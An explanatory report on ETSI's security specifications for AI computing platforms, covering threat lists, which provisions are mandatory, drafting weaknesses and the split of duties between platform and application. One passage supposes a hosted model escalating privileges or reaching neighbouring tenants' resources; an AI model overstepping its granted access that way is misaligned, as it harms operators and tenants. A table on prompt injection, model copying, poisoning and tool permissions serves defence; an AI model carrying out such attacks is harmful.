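# Security requirements for the computing platforms that run AI training and inference

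## What is an AI computing platform, and what must be protected on it?

An AI computing platform consists of the servers, accelerators, system software and management software that organisations use to train and run AI models. An accelerator is a processor specialised for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU). The rest of the server, including its general-purpose processor, memory and operating system, is the host, which controls the accelerators. Platforms range from a single server on a factory site to a data-centre cluster that a cloud company rents to many customers at once.

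The security of an AI model or application depends on the platform it runs on, because whoever controls the platform can read and change anything running there unless special hardware prevents it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published two documents on the security of these platforms. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) is a non-binding study of threats and possible defences. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) is a specification for platform designers that sets the requirements a platform must meet to conform. Both documents are written for data centres and for edge computing, which uses servers placed close to the users or sensors they serve. Makers of phones and embedded devices may adapt the framework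 to their smaller resources.

### Three layers

ETSI divides the platform into three layers. The hardware layer contains the processors, accelerators, memory, disks and network cards. Above it, the basic software layer makes the hardware usable. It consists of the operating system, the chip maker's libraries and drivers, and the virtualisation software that splits one physical machine into several virtual machines or containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). The application enabling layer contains what AI developers work with directly, such as the deep learning frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, other development kits, and software for managing the whole platform.

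In ETSI's 2023 report, only the hardware and the basic software form the core of a platform. The application enabling layer is optional because its contents vary with the use and most of them do not depend on the particular chips. One supplier's "secure AI platform" may therefore stop at the operating system, while another's includes the application enabling layer. ETSI's 2026 specification describes a typical platform as one AI server or a cluster of them, with virtual machines and containers on top and scheduling software that assigns resources and tasks.

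### Who is involved

This report refers to four parties throughout. The platform operator owns or runs the machines. The model provider has trained a model and usually wants to keep its parameters secret. The application provider builds a product around a model and is responsible to its users. A tenant is any customer or group that shares the platform with others, so a model provider that rents capacity in someone else's data centre is also a tenant.

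One organisation can have several of these roles at once. ETSI (2025), in its baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, instead uses the categories of developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities, and notes that a company which builds and deploys a model is both developer and system operator. The platform documents need to separate operator from tenant because the two may have reason to distrust each other. In Cohere's *Security Model*, which the AI company published for its own encrypted hosting service, the infrastructure provider is a highly privileged party that can read anything in the host's memory unless confidential computing prevents it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and models during processing. Even with this protection, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, from the largest maker of AI accelerators, treats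 the operator as trusted for availability, since the operator can still delete the workload, block its network or decline to schedule it.

### One request and one training job

An application must load a trained model from storage before users send it queries, called inference requests. In the data-centre arrangement that ETSI described in 2023, an encryption and decryption module runs in the same container as the application. When the application specifies a model file, the module sends the tenant's identity to a security management module on a separate server, receives the right key, decrypts the file and passes the decrypted model to the application. The model's parameters then remain unencrypted in working memory unless the platform has hardware to hide them there.

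The user's query enters through the network card and reaches the application's gateway, the program that receives queries and returns answers. The gateway may send the query to a detection engine, a second model trained to recognise hostile queries. Waiting for the engine's verdict stops more attacks but delays every answer. If the gateway forwards the query without waiting, the verdict can only affect how it treats later queries. The query then passes down through the framework and the chip maker's libraries to the accelerator. Where tenants share the accelerator, an isolation module selects this tenant's portion, runs the computation there and returns the result.

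A training job takes longer and brings more assets onto the machine. An administrator first reserves accelerator capacity for the tenant, up to a fixed quota, and the scheduling software assigns the job to one or more servers. The job loads a training dataset and a training script, which contains the algorithm and its settings. The framework executes the script, passing data to the accelerators and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters. Meanwhile, three monitors track the hardware, the system software and the training program. When one raises an alert, a recovery module saves the intermediate data, identifies the cause, moves the work to other accelerators or restarts the software, and resumes the run.

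When training ends, the platform encrypts the model and writes it to storage. ETSI extends the example to a model trained in a data centre and used at the edge. The developer uploads a container image with the encrypted model to a registry, ties the decryption key to one accelerator on an edge server, and starts the container there. Any other accelerator that receives a copy of the image cannot decrypt the model, because it does not hold the key.

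Along both paths, the platform handles what ETSI calls AI assets, meaning anything of value to an organisation in connection with AI, including models, datasets and training scripts. An asset's exposure depends on whether it is stored, in transit or in use. A model can be encrypted on disk or in transit but normally not while in use, so ETSI counts theft from storage and theft from memory as separate threats.

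### The security terms

Security engineers judge harm to an asset by its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. ETSI (2022), a report on the role of hardware in AI security, takes its definitions of these goals from the US standards institute NIST. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority, and availability means those entitled to use it can do so promptly and reliably. Integrity is unusually hard to restore in AI. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) warns that once a model has learned from malicious data, undoing the effect is extremely difficult without substantial retraining.

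Encryption protects confidentiality by making data unreadable without a key. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if even one character of the file changes. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from some data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly that data. The usual way to protect a dataset's integrity, as ETSI described it in 2022, is to hash the data, sign the hashes and store them for later comparison. The comparison reveals changes but does not prevent them, and compromised hardware could falsify the result.

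Firmware is the low-level software, stored in a device, that starts and controls it. A server has firmware in its main board, accelerators, network cards and disks. Because firmware runs before the operating system, malicious code in it can interfere with everything that starts later.

A root of trust is a component that is assumed to behave correctly, so it can perform the first check without being checked itself. Designers usually build it in hardware, where malicious software cannot alter it, and keep it small because every function inside it must also be assumed to work correctly. The root starts a chain of trust, in which each component checks the next before handing over control. The root checks the firmware, the firmware checks the program that loads the operating system, and so on.

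A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor and its memory. It is meant to keep code and data private and unaltered even when the operating system is malicious or an attacker has administrator rights. ETSI uses the broader term hardware-mediated execution enclave, or HMEE, for such areas. Each processor maker has its own, mostly incompatible design. ETSI warned in 2022 that an enclave does not fix faults in the program inside it.

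Attestation lets someone find out remotely what a machine is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a scheme in which the machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. For example, a model provider could withhold a decryption key until a server in a rented data centre passes this check.

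### Threats to the platform

ETSI's 2023 threat analysis has two parts, one for the platform itself and one for the assets on it. The platform part lists 16 threats in seven groups.

| Group | Number of threats | Example | Effect on AI assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical destruction | 1 | Fire or water ruins the servers | Direct |
| Outsider manipulation | 3 | An attacker connects to an open debugging port | Indirect |
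| Insider manipulation | 2 | The holder of an ordinary account acquires administrator rights | Indirect |
| Tampering | 3 | An attacker inserts malicious code into a device's firmware | Indirect |
| Data attack | 2 | Someone with access to the room steals a disk | Direct |
| Communication attack | 4 | An eavesdropper reads traffic to and from the platform | Three direct, one indirect |
| Occupation | 1 | An attacker takes complete control by physical means or social engineering | Direct |

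Seven of the 16 threats are direct and nine are indirect. A direct threat harms an AI asset immediately, as when a thief steals a disk that holds a model. An indirect threat puts the attacker in a position to harm assets later. For example, resetting the system clock does not change a model or leak data, but it makes the order of events in the logs unreliable, which can help an attacker hide later actions.

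The labels "direct" and "indirect" do not measure severity. Malicious firmware is labelled indirect, although it can give an attacker lasting control over everything on the server, while a flood of traffic that makes the service unreachable for an hour is labelled direct. The labels are also not entirely consistent. In a sideways attack, one of the insider threats, a tenant uses its own virtual machine or container to reach another tenant's resources. ETSI labels this threat indirect, although the consequence it lists is leakage, tampering or theft of other users' assets, which sounds as direct as anything in the list. A designer who dealt with the direct threats first would be misreading the analysis, because most ways of gaining control of a platform are labelled indirect.

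### Threats to the assets

The second part lists 21 threats by asset and gives the security goal at stake for each. Seven concern confidentiality, eight integrity and six availability.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 3 | 2 | An attacker copies the parameters from memory while the model runs |
| Training data | 2 | 2 | 2 | An attacker slips a forged dataset into the training system |
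| Test data | 0 | 1 | 0 | An attacker alters the test set so that testing misses a serious error |
| Inference data | 1 | 0 | 0 | An eavesdropper reads users' queries |
| Training script | 1 | 2 | 2 | A thief copies the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces |

Models account for eight entries, more than any other asset. ETSI's reason for keeping them secret is commercial, since a good model takes a great deal of computing, data and labour to build. The entries also include incomplete erasure, an easily overlooked threat to confidentiality. If an operator deletes a model or dataset carelessly, a later user of the same disk may recover it. Other entries seem to understate the harm. For example, ETSI's 2023 analysis lists only longer training and wasted resources as the consequences of tampering with a training script. ETSI's later threat ontology (2025) treats the same kind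 of attack as far more serious, because an edit to training code can change how the model behaves everywhere it is deployed. The later account is more convincing, and it makes the script nearly as important to protect as the model.

ETSI states that neither list is exhaustive. Both omit theft of a test set, and they cover alteration of a query after it has safely reached the platform only as a result of complete takeover. More surprisingly, neither covers an attacker who only sends queries. Such an attacker can craft inputs that mislead the model, or collect enough answers to build a copy of it. ETSI includes a detection engine in the inference path to catch both attacks, but neither list has an entry for them.

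### What the analysis leaves out

The 2023 requirements do not address two of the 16 platform threats: physical destruction, and complete takeover by physical means or social engineering. ETSI excluded them because its report dealt with security requirements and technology. That is understandable for fire and flood, which are handled by protecting the building and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. It is harder to justify for takeover, the only platform threat that ETSI marks as directly endangering confidentiality, integrity and availability together. Takeover can also result from something as ordinary as a caller tricking an administrator into giving up a password.

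In 2026 ETSI adopted the whole threat analysis "without change" as the basis of the new specification but did not repeat the exclusion, so someone who reads only the newer document could conclude that its requirements address all 16 platform threats. The specification adds protection for assets during processing, which can limit what a dishonest administrator sees. But it contains no requirement aimed at social engineering, and the recovery system it describes is supposed to work in all conditions "except for physical destruction".

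The hosted model is not the attacker in any of the 37 threats. Models appear in the lists only as things to steal, alter, forge, delete or destroy. The 2025 ontology is broader and covers AI "both as a threat agent and as an attack target", but its examples of hostile AI are tools that people use, such as automated phishing and faked voices. ETSI names data owners, providers, consumers and outsiders as the actors for a deployed system, but not the system itself.

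Some of the platform threats on ETSI's list would also describe a misbehaving model with little rewording. The two insider threats, gaining extra rights and moving into a neighbour's resources, both start from legitimate access to the machine, and a model that can write and execute code inside a container has that access. Encryption, enclaves and attestation keep other people away from the model, but they do not protect against a model that misuses access its tenant has properly given it. A designer who wants the platform to contain its own workload has to add that threat to ETSI's list.

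## What does the baseline require, and how firmly?

ETSI's 2026 specification responds to these threats with six groups of requirements for the platform and seven security services for its users. These make up the baseline, the minimum for any AI computing platform in a data centre or at the edge. Some provisions are mandatory and others are advice, so a supplier can conform without following all of them. For example, a conforming platform must block remote access to its most powerful accounts, but it need not detect intruders.

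### How ETSI marks an obligation

ETSI's Drafting Rules (2026) reserve "shall" for requirements, "from which no deviation is permitted", and use "should" for recommendations, which are courses of action that ETSI prefers but does not require. A supplier can therefore ignore every "should" in the specification and still conform to it.

A provision's force also depends on where it appears. Normative parts of a document contain what a product has to meet, while informative parts help the reader and cannot contain requirements. Every annex is labelled as one or the other in its heading. In the platform specification, Annexes A and F are normative and relate the platform to two other ETSI standards. Annexes B to E are informative and describe security components, mechanisms, sample deployments and the model bill of materials, a structured record of the data, earlier models and other ingredients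 that went into a model. The list of changes from ETSI (2026) shows that the September edition of the drafting rules only corrected a typing error, so the same rules applied when the specification came out in May 2026.

Readers easily miss the difference between "shall" and "should", because "should" often expresses a duty in everyday English. ETSI (2026) announced "mandatory security requirements" that platforms "should meet" in its own press release. Help Net Security's trade-press summary, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, uses "should" for both accelerator isolation and training recovery, where the specification uses "shall".

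Protections also differ in whether the platform or the user starts them. In its 2023 report, ETSI distinguished security functions from security services. The platform runs a security function by itself, such as checking a program's integrity before starting it. A security service is a tool or programming interface that users have to call, such as an encryption tool for model files. A mandatory service may therefore protect nothing until someone uses it. The 2023 report treated accelerator isolation, training recovery and attack detection as functions. In 2026 ETSI called all seven protections services and no longer explained the term. The term doesn't fit training recovery well, because recovery is supposed to start when something fails, whether or not a user asks for it.

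### The six groups and seven services

The table shows how firm each provision is, based on its verb. Secure boot is a start-up process in which the machine verifies each piece of software before running it. Root is the administrator privilege that gives unlimited control of a machine.

| Group or service (clause) | Status | Mandatory provisions | Recommended provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements for the platform** | | | |
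| Identity management and access control (5.1.2) | Mandatory | Apply least privilege; disable external physical ports after manufacture; control access through physical ports; prohibit remote access to accounts with root privilege; admit only authenticated and authorised parties | None |
| Integrity protection (5.1.3) | Mixed | Use secure boot | Check a model's integrity before inference |
| Data protection (5.1.4) | Mandatory | Prevent exposure of data in transit; exchange data only with authenticated and authorised parties; back up and restore system settings | None |
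| Secure audit (5.1.5) | Mixed | Log events concerning AI assets; restrict access to the logs | Prevent changes to recorded entries |
| Secure response (5.1.6) | Recommended | None | Monitor and control network traffic; detect intrusions; detect anomalies in files, processes, containers and accounts |
| Resilience (5.1.7) | Recommended | None | Monitor accelerators and adjust them when they behave abnormally; keep a safe mode for recovery |
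| **Security services** | | | |
| Protection in transmission and storage (5.2.2) | Mandatory | Keep models and datasets confidential; keep each tenant out of other tenants' content | Let tenants manage their own keys; make it hard for tenants to detect one another; tie decryption to a chosen accelerator; verify integrity before use |
| Protection in processing (5.2.3) | Mandatory | Provide secure, isolated environments | Protect the link between processor and accelerator; withstand denial-of-service attacks; detect unusual model activity |
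| Accelerator isolation (5.2.4) | Mandatory | Reserve each tenant's share; enforce quotas; restrict access, including administrators' access; separate traffic to remote accelerators | Isolate in hardware; separate prompts, data and reasoning |
| Training recovery (5.2.5) | Mandatory for training | Detect faults in chips, servers and the network; restore the run to the point of failure; resume it | None |
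| Inference attack detection (5.2.6) | Recommended | None | Detect misleading inputs, model theft and leaks of sensitive data through results |
| Protection of AI logs (5.2.7) | Mandatory | Accept logs from users; restrict access, including administrators' access | Verify integrity and raise alerts; transfer logs to a trusted third party; back them up |
| Model bill of materials (5.2.8) | Recommended | If the platform offers the service: accept information, protect the key and issue proof | Use hardware to derive and protect the key |

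Of the 18 provisions the table lists for the six groups, eleven are mandatory and seven are recommended. Most of the mandatory ones keep unauthorised people or software out, while nearly all the provisions for detecting and resisting an attack in progress are recommended. ETSI gives no reason for the split. Perhaps a firm rule is easier to write for a port, which is either on or off, than for an intrusion detector, which can work more or less well.

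The split between requirements and recommendations leaves gaps. In 2023 ETSI listed the threats that each group of protections reduces, except for the resilience group. Secure response was the only group it matched to malicious software that an attacker installs on the platform, and every measure in that group is now a recommendation. ETSI matched floods of traffic to secure response and secure audit, but an audit log can only record a flood.

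The ETSI specification also requires a platform to keep a stored model secret, but only recommends checking that nobody has altered it. This recommendation appears under both integrity protection and the storage service. Yet ETSI's analysis lists more threats to the integrity of assets than to their confidentiality. Secure boot does not check the model, because it verifies the system software, and an application loads its model later. A platform could therefore meet every mandatory provision on integrity, start correctly and still use a forged model file to answer queries.

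Monitoring accelerators is only a recommendation under resilience, but some monitoring is mandatory for training platforms because their recovery service must be able to detect faults in chips, servers and the network. A supplier whose platform runs only inference does not have this obligation.

In clause 4, the specification's overview, ETSI writes that a platform "shall support" all six groups, including secure response and resilience, but the detailed clauses make every measure in those two groups a "should". The most sensible reading is that a platform needs some means of response and resilience and that the supplier chooses which. A supplier could also argue that the detailed clauses prevail and that it does not have to implement anything in either group.

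The overview also states that a platform must make provision to support the requirements for transparency and explicability of AI processing in another ETSI standard, TS 104 224. This is the only standard that ETSI lists as necessary for applying the specification, but it does not appear in the security clauses.

### From report to specification

A simple comparison with the 2023 report exaggerates how much ETSI's position hardened. The earlier document is a Group Report, and ETSI's guidance to authors bars "shall" from Group Reports. Secure boot, the ban on remote root access, protection of data in transit and backups of system settings were recommendations in 2023, but the document type allowed nothing stronger. The provisions that the committee left as recommendations when it could have made them mandatory are better evidence of its priorities. They include traffic control, intrusion detection,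 accelerator monitoring and the safe mode, which moved into the specification almost word for word.

Some provisions became stronger or broader. ETSI's 2023 report permitted suppliers to tie decryption to a particular accelerator, and ETSI now recommends this. The report also recommended accelerator isolation for data centres where tenants share hardware. In 2026 ETSI made isolation mandatory without that condition and noted that its requirements also apply at the edge unless it specifies otherwise. Read literally, this requires a factory's edge server with a single user to offer a service for separating tenants.

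Other provisions became weaker. The 2023 report recommended support for hardware security chips and remote attestation. The new main text mentions both only in an example of how a platform might provide secure boot, so it does not even recommend attestation. The report also recommended logging logins, configuration changes and resource use. The new secure audit group covers only events concerning AI assets, so the logs need not record an intruder's login unless the intruder accesses a model, a dataset or another such asset.

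The specification adds two services, protection in processing and the model bill of materials. It also adds recommendations to check models before inference and to look for anomalies in the operating system. Protection in processing is less demanding than it may appear, because ETSI requires "secure and isolated environments" in the mandatory text without mentioning enclaves or attestation. That clause's list of suitable components includes fault detectors and a resource isolation module, but not enclaves. ETSI describes confidential computing in detail, including a procedure that joins an enclave on the host to one on the accelerator, but only in informative annexes.

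A supplier could therefore argue that ordinary virtual machines satisfy the requirement, although an operator can normally read their memory. A model provider that wants protection from the operator has to ask for confidential computing by name.

### How the components became optional

Annex B describes 22 security components, including hardware roots of trust, enclaves, and keys that the manufacturer fixes in each device. Earlier drafts came closer to requiring them. According to the drafting history ETSI printed with the specification, the committee converted an earlier draft into the present format in December 2023. It moved the material that is now Annex B out of the main text in January 2026, and replaced "shall" with "should" in the annex in March, two months before publication.

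The history gives no reason for the March change. It may have been an editorial correction, since a "shall" in an informative annex would break the Drafting Rules. Either way, a supplier must provide secure boot, for example, but no provision requires it to use the boot modules or roots of trust in Annex B.

There is a good case for leaving this choice open. ETSI notes that vendors may combine components, and that the connections between components are neither directly visible nor testable. A rule that nobody can test is of little use, and a rule about outcomes allows new hardware designs. The disadvantage is that buyers cannot infer from a claim of conformity that a server contains any particular component. The specification's scope statement may mislead them, because it still refers to "the components to be implemented in the platform". But ETSI's guide to the parts of its documents classes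 the scope as informative, so the phrase is not binding.

### Wording that a supplier could exploit

The most serious drafting problem is in the clause on accelerator isolation. Its opening sentence requires an isolation service, but most of the detail appears under "EXAMPLE 1", including the rules that tenants may not use one another's resources or exceed their quotas. The rules on administrators' access and separate network traffic appear under "EXAMPLE 2". ETSI's Drafting Rules state that notes and examples "shall not contain requirements". On a strict reading, only the opening sentence is binding, so a supplier could decide for itself what isolation means.

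A layout error is the more likely explanation. The list begins with "The service shall satisfy the following requirements", wording that ETSI uses elsewhere to introduce ordinary requirements. The second example starts by explaining hardware isolation, but the rules that follow are unrelated to it. In 2023 the rules on resources and quotas were in the ordinary text. The specification also contains other errors, such as a reference to the wrong clause for the encryption module. The Drafting Rules provide an "END of EXAMPLE" marker for cases where readers might not see where an example stops, but the specification does not use it here. The provisions were almost certainly meant to be binding, but a customer that depends on them would be safer copying them into its contract.

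The rule on physical ports has a different fault. In 2023 ETSI recommended that makers either disable ports such as JTAG, which engineers use to test and debug hardware, or control access to them. The 2026 text requires both. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because a disabled port gives no access to control, and a server with all its external physical interfaces disabled would have no network connection. Presumably ETSI means that makers must disable a platform's debugging ports and control access to the ports that remain in use. That would be stricter than the 2023 text, which let maintenance engineers use a debugging port under access control. ETSI could have made this clear by requiring makers to disable only the ports that the platform does not need in operation.

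Some lists also mix obligations with recommendations. ETSI introduces the details of the storage service with "should", but uses "shall" in the item that prevents tenants from accessing each other's content. In the clause on processing, the introduction uses "shall" and three of the four items use "should". The heading "requirements" doesn't always indicate obligations either, since everything listed under it for secure response is a recommendation.

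ETSI adds to the confusion in two notes, where it writes that training recovery and log protection "should be a requirement" for certain platforms, mainly those in data centres. An edge supplier might read the note on logs as an exemption, but the main text makes log protection mandatory without limiting it to those platforms.

### A baseline borrowed from consumer devices

The 2023 report had a seventh group of protections, called system hardening, which is missing from the 2026 list. In it ETSI recommended five measures:

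- disable unnecessary physical and logical interfaces;
- remove software modules that the platform does not need;
- fix all known high-risk vulnerabilities;
- separate the management network from the network that carries users' data;
- give each process the fewest permissions it can work with, and never root.

This group was important because it was the only one the report matched to attackers who exploit known vulnerabilities. The security clauses of the new specification contain no rule about fixing vulnerabilities.

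Most of the subject is now covered through EN 303 645, ETSI's security baseline for internet-connected consumer devices. Annex A of the platform specification lists 78 provisions from that standard, 36 mandatory and 42 recommended. Of the mandatory provisions, 11 apply unconditionally and 25 apply only in certain circumstances, such as when the device has a debugging interface or accepts passwords. The list covers vulnerability reports, software updates and exposed interfaces, and it recommends the principle of least privilege. None of its headings concerns a separate management network, which a household device is unlikely to have. That measure seems to have been dropped, although whoever controls a data centre's management network may be able to control its servers.

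It is unclear how firmly the borrowed provisions bind. ETSI writes in the overview that they "apply" and places the list in a normative annex, which both suggest an obligation. But it also lists EN 303 645 as an informative reference, a category it describes as "not required for conformance". These statements are hard to reconcile, because the annex gives only the numbers of the provisions and nobody can follow them without opening EN 303 645. The Drafting Rules also tell authors not to express requirements in the present tense, as "apply" does. A normative annex ought to outweigh the classification of a reference, so the mandatory provisions probably bind, though a supplier could cite ETSI's wording to argue otherwise.

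ETSI is similarly careless about default passwords. A summary table in the overview marks the rule against universal default passwords as not applicable to AI platforms, but Annex A makes the same rule mandatory wherever users or machines can authenticate with passwords. The annex is more sensible, because servers commonly have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote management, which ETSI recommends using to recover a platform after an attack. An attacker who can log in to this controller with a factory password can use it to get into the server.

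The rest of the summary table is little help. Eleven of its 14 rows are blank, including the one on software integrity, where secure boot plainly belongs. The row on secure storage of sensitive parameters, such as keys, points to a clause that requires backups but does not mention protecting their contents.

Borrowing from EN 303 645 is still reasonable. Much of what it covers, such as updates, vulnerability reports and unused interfaces, matters for any networked computer, so ETSI did not need to write it all again. The borrowed list is also more detailed in places than the old hardening group. It has 19 provisions on software updates, where the 2023 report had a single line about fixing vulnerabilities. Edge servers resemble consumer devices in that they may stand unattended where outsiders can reach them. The list also comes from a ready-made conformity form, with columns where a supplier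 can record what it supports.

The objection is that ETSI copied the list without adapting it. The annex is supposed to mark provisions that do not apply directly to AI platforms, but it marks none. Its conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device" and to consumers' consent. One condition allows for devices too limited to support an update mechanism, a limitation that a server training AI models is unlikely to have. The list also does not distinguish the operator from its tenants, who may have reason to distrust the operator.

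The objection applies more to how the idea was carried out than to the idea itself. EN 303 645 can supply the general rules if someone decides which of them apply to a server and restores what else the 2023 report included. Until ETSI does this, a buyer can fill most of the gap by also asking for the five hardening measures.

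## Where does the platform's job end and the model's or application's begin?

The platform specification sets out what a machine has to do, but many attacks on AI work without compromising the machine. A misleading question, or a web page with hidden instructions, reaches a model through a channel that the platform is meant to keep open. A separate ETSI standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), covers the organisations that build and run AI systems. Annex F of the platform specification matches provisions of that standard to the platform's own requirements, and is the closest ETSI comes to separating the platform's duties from everyone else's.

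### The baseline for models and systems

ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, a notice from the British technology trade association techUK, traces the contents to guidelines by the British and American cyber security agencies and to a UK government code of practice.

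The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not those that academics build only for research. It sets out 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions across five phases of a system's life. The last column of the table shows how many provisions Annex F matches to the platform.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | In Annex F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Raise awareness of threats; design for security; manage risks; enable human responsibility | 26 | 2 |
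| Secure development | Protect assets; secure the infrastructure; secure the supply chain; document data, models and prompts; test | 31 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 5 | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | Supply updates; monitor behaviour | 8 | 2 |
| Secure end of life | Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 1 |

ETSI addresses 11 of the 13 principles to both developers and system operators. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, while a system operator deploys or maintains one within its own infrastructure. Developers alone are responsible for documentation. The principle on communication has no stated audience, but system operators have tasks under all five of its provisions. Three of the principles are also addressed to data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of data. For end-users and affected entities, the principles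 mostly provide protection.

Most of the provisions are instructions to an organisation, such as to train its staff, assess its suppliers or publish a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. A server can at most supply a tool or a record that helps the organisation do these things.

### What a platform can take on

Annex F lists 19 of the 72 provisions, and a platform is well suited to helping developers meet some of them. Developers must keep separate environments for development and tuning, which access control and accelerator isolation make easier. They must also protect training and test data from unauthorised access, and the platform's encryption and protected processing help protect it. Developers must keep an audit trail too, for which ETSI points to the platform's logs and the model bill of materials.

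Other pairings are weak:

- The five deployment provisions concern what system operators tell and do for end-users, for example about how the system uses their data and where it is likely to fail. Annex F matches them to no particular platform requirement and offers only a general remark that the platform reinforces earlier choices.
- Developers must check and clean the data and inputs they use. Annex F answers with services that mainly encrypt and isolate data, which protect a malicious file as carefully as a good one.
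- An organisation that hands a model to a new owner must securely dispose of it. The annex offers the model bill of materials, which can help trace a model but doesn't delete anything.
- System operators must log system and user actions, whereas the platform's audit requirement covers only events concerning AI assets.

Annex F also omits provisions that a platform could support. One requires developers to protect confidential model weights, the parameters that a model learns in training. The annex lists the two provisions next to it but not this one, even though the platform's storage service exists to protect those weights. Another requires developers to release hashes of the model components they share. A platform that checks models before inference could compare them with those hashes. Many of the other omissions make sense, because a platform has no part in staff training, independent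 security testing or deciding when a human should review an output.

ETSI's decision to give the platform the role of system operator is more confusing. The label suits a company that runs a model on its own servers and sells the answers, but not one that rents out bare machines, since its tenants choose and deploy the models. In EN 304 223 itself, ETSI treats cloud companies as outside suppliers and advises developers and system operators to obtain their help by contract. System operators also have duties that no machine can perform, such as justifying in writing why they chose a poorly documented model. It makes more sense to regard the platform as something a system operator uses, and to specify in the contract which company is the operator.

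The two documents also differ in how binding they are. EN 304 223 obliges developers and system operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, but Annex F only recommends that platforms provide a detection service to support this. A conforming platform may therefore have no detector, and its tenants would still have to meet their own obligation.

### Eight attacks and the layer that can stop them

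The table sorts eight attacks by who can prevent them and who can only detect them. An adversarial input is data crafted by an attacker to make a model make a mistake, such as a slightly altered image. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as sending an email.

| Attack | Who can prevent it | Who can only detect it | Reason |
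|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a stored weight file | Platform, with encryption and access control | Model provider, if a copy turns up | The thief takes a file and never needs to run the model |
| An administrator reads the model from memory | Platform, with a trusted execution environment | Platform logs, which may show the login but not the reading | Ordinary access control does not keep administrators out |
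| Altered firmware | Platform, by refusing to run it | Tenant, through attestation | Firmware runs before the model and the application |
| Poisoned training data | Developer, by choosing and filtering sources; platform, for tampering after the data arrives | Developer, through testing, often too late | A hash can prove that data has not changed, but not that it was harmless |
| Adversarial input | Nobody reliably; training and input checks reduce the risk | Platform's detection service | A permitted user sends data in a valid format |
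| Prompt injection | Nobody reliably; the application can limit the damage | Platform's detection service | The model receives instructions and data together |
| Copying a model through queries | Application, which can slow it with limits on use | Platform's detection service | Each query looks normal and only the pattern is suspicious |
| Excessive tool permissions | Application, by granting fewer | Platform, by logging unusual traffic | The platform has no record of what the task requires |

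Theft, memory reading and altered firmware are problems of access. A platform can deal with them without understanding the model, by checking a key, an account or a piece of software against a list of what it should allow. Adversarial inputs, prompt injection and copying use access the attacker already has. Stopping them requires judging what the data means or what the user is trying to do, which the application provider can usually do better than the platform operator.

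Protecting against poisoned data is partly the platform's job and partly the developer's. If someone alters a dataset on the platform's disks, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and the platform can refuse to use it. But if the data was already poisoned when the developer collected it, the hash will match and the platform's check won't detect the problem. ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover such data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording at least each page's address and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a website carried poisoned text on certain dates, the developer can then check whether the dataset includes it. The developer has to create these records, and the platform can protect them from alteration.

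An application can use rate limits to slow an attack that it can't rule out. ETSI requires developers who offer outside customers a model through an API to control attacks made through it, for example with rate limits. Suppose an attacker needs a million answers to build a useful copy of the model, and each account is limited to 1,000 questions a day. The attacker would need almost three years with one account, but only ten days with a hundred. The limit is therefore only as effective as the checks on who may open an account, and the company that sells access is responsible for those checks.

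Tool permissions are the clearest example of a control that belongs to the application. An email assistant that only needs to draft replies might also have permission to send and delete messages. ETSI requires developers and system operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each permission they grant. The platform has its own least-privilege rule, but that rule covers accounts and resources on the server, and the mailbox is elsewhere. When the assistant deletes a message, the command leaves through an authorised connection, probably encrypted, and looks like any other traffic. The platform could block all connections to the mail server, but then the assistant couldn't do its job.

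### Should the platform look for attacks in queries?

The inference attack detection service is the most debatable of the platform's responsibilities, because ETSI recommends that platforms look for attacks they can't prevent. In the 2023 reference design, the engine that screens queries for the application's gateway uses a detection model to estimate whether a query is hostile and a policy module to turn that estimate into a verdict.

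The gateway can hold each query until the engine returns a verdict, which blocks more attacks but adds delay, or it can forward the query immediately and treat the verdict as a warning. The better choice depends on how many queries the attack needs. Copying a model takes many, so a verdict that arrives after the first hundred is still useful. A prompt injection may need only one, and the model may have revealed a secret or called a tool before the warning arrives. An application that can take actions therefore has much more reason to accept the delay.

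In both arrangements, the gateway controls the response to the detector's verdict, and ETSI places that decision outside the platform. Even a perfect detector would therefore have no effect if the application provider ignored its verdicts.

The detector is also supposed to be model-agnostic, which means it works without access to the model's internals. ETSI reasons that a platform hosts many kinds of model and should not be responsible for examining each of them. This makes the service easier to offer and lets model providers keep their designs private, but it also means the detector cannot use a model's internal states as evidence. EN 304 223 advises developers and system operators to monitor those states if doing so would help them address threats. Together, the two documents imply that the platform should examine queries from outside the model, while the model provider monitors its internal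 states.

ETSI argued in 2023 that the platform is the best place to meet security needs that many applications share, which supports putting a detector there. A small application provider may have nobody who can train a detection model, while a platform operator can maintain one for hundreds of customers and replace it when attacks change. The operator can also measure electricity use and running time directly, which helps it notice the energy and latency attacks that ETSI added to the service in 2026. In these attacks, someone sends inputs that make the model use as much electricity or time as possible.

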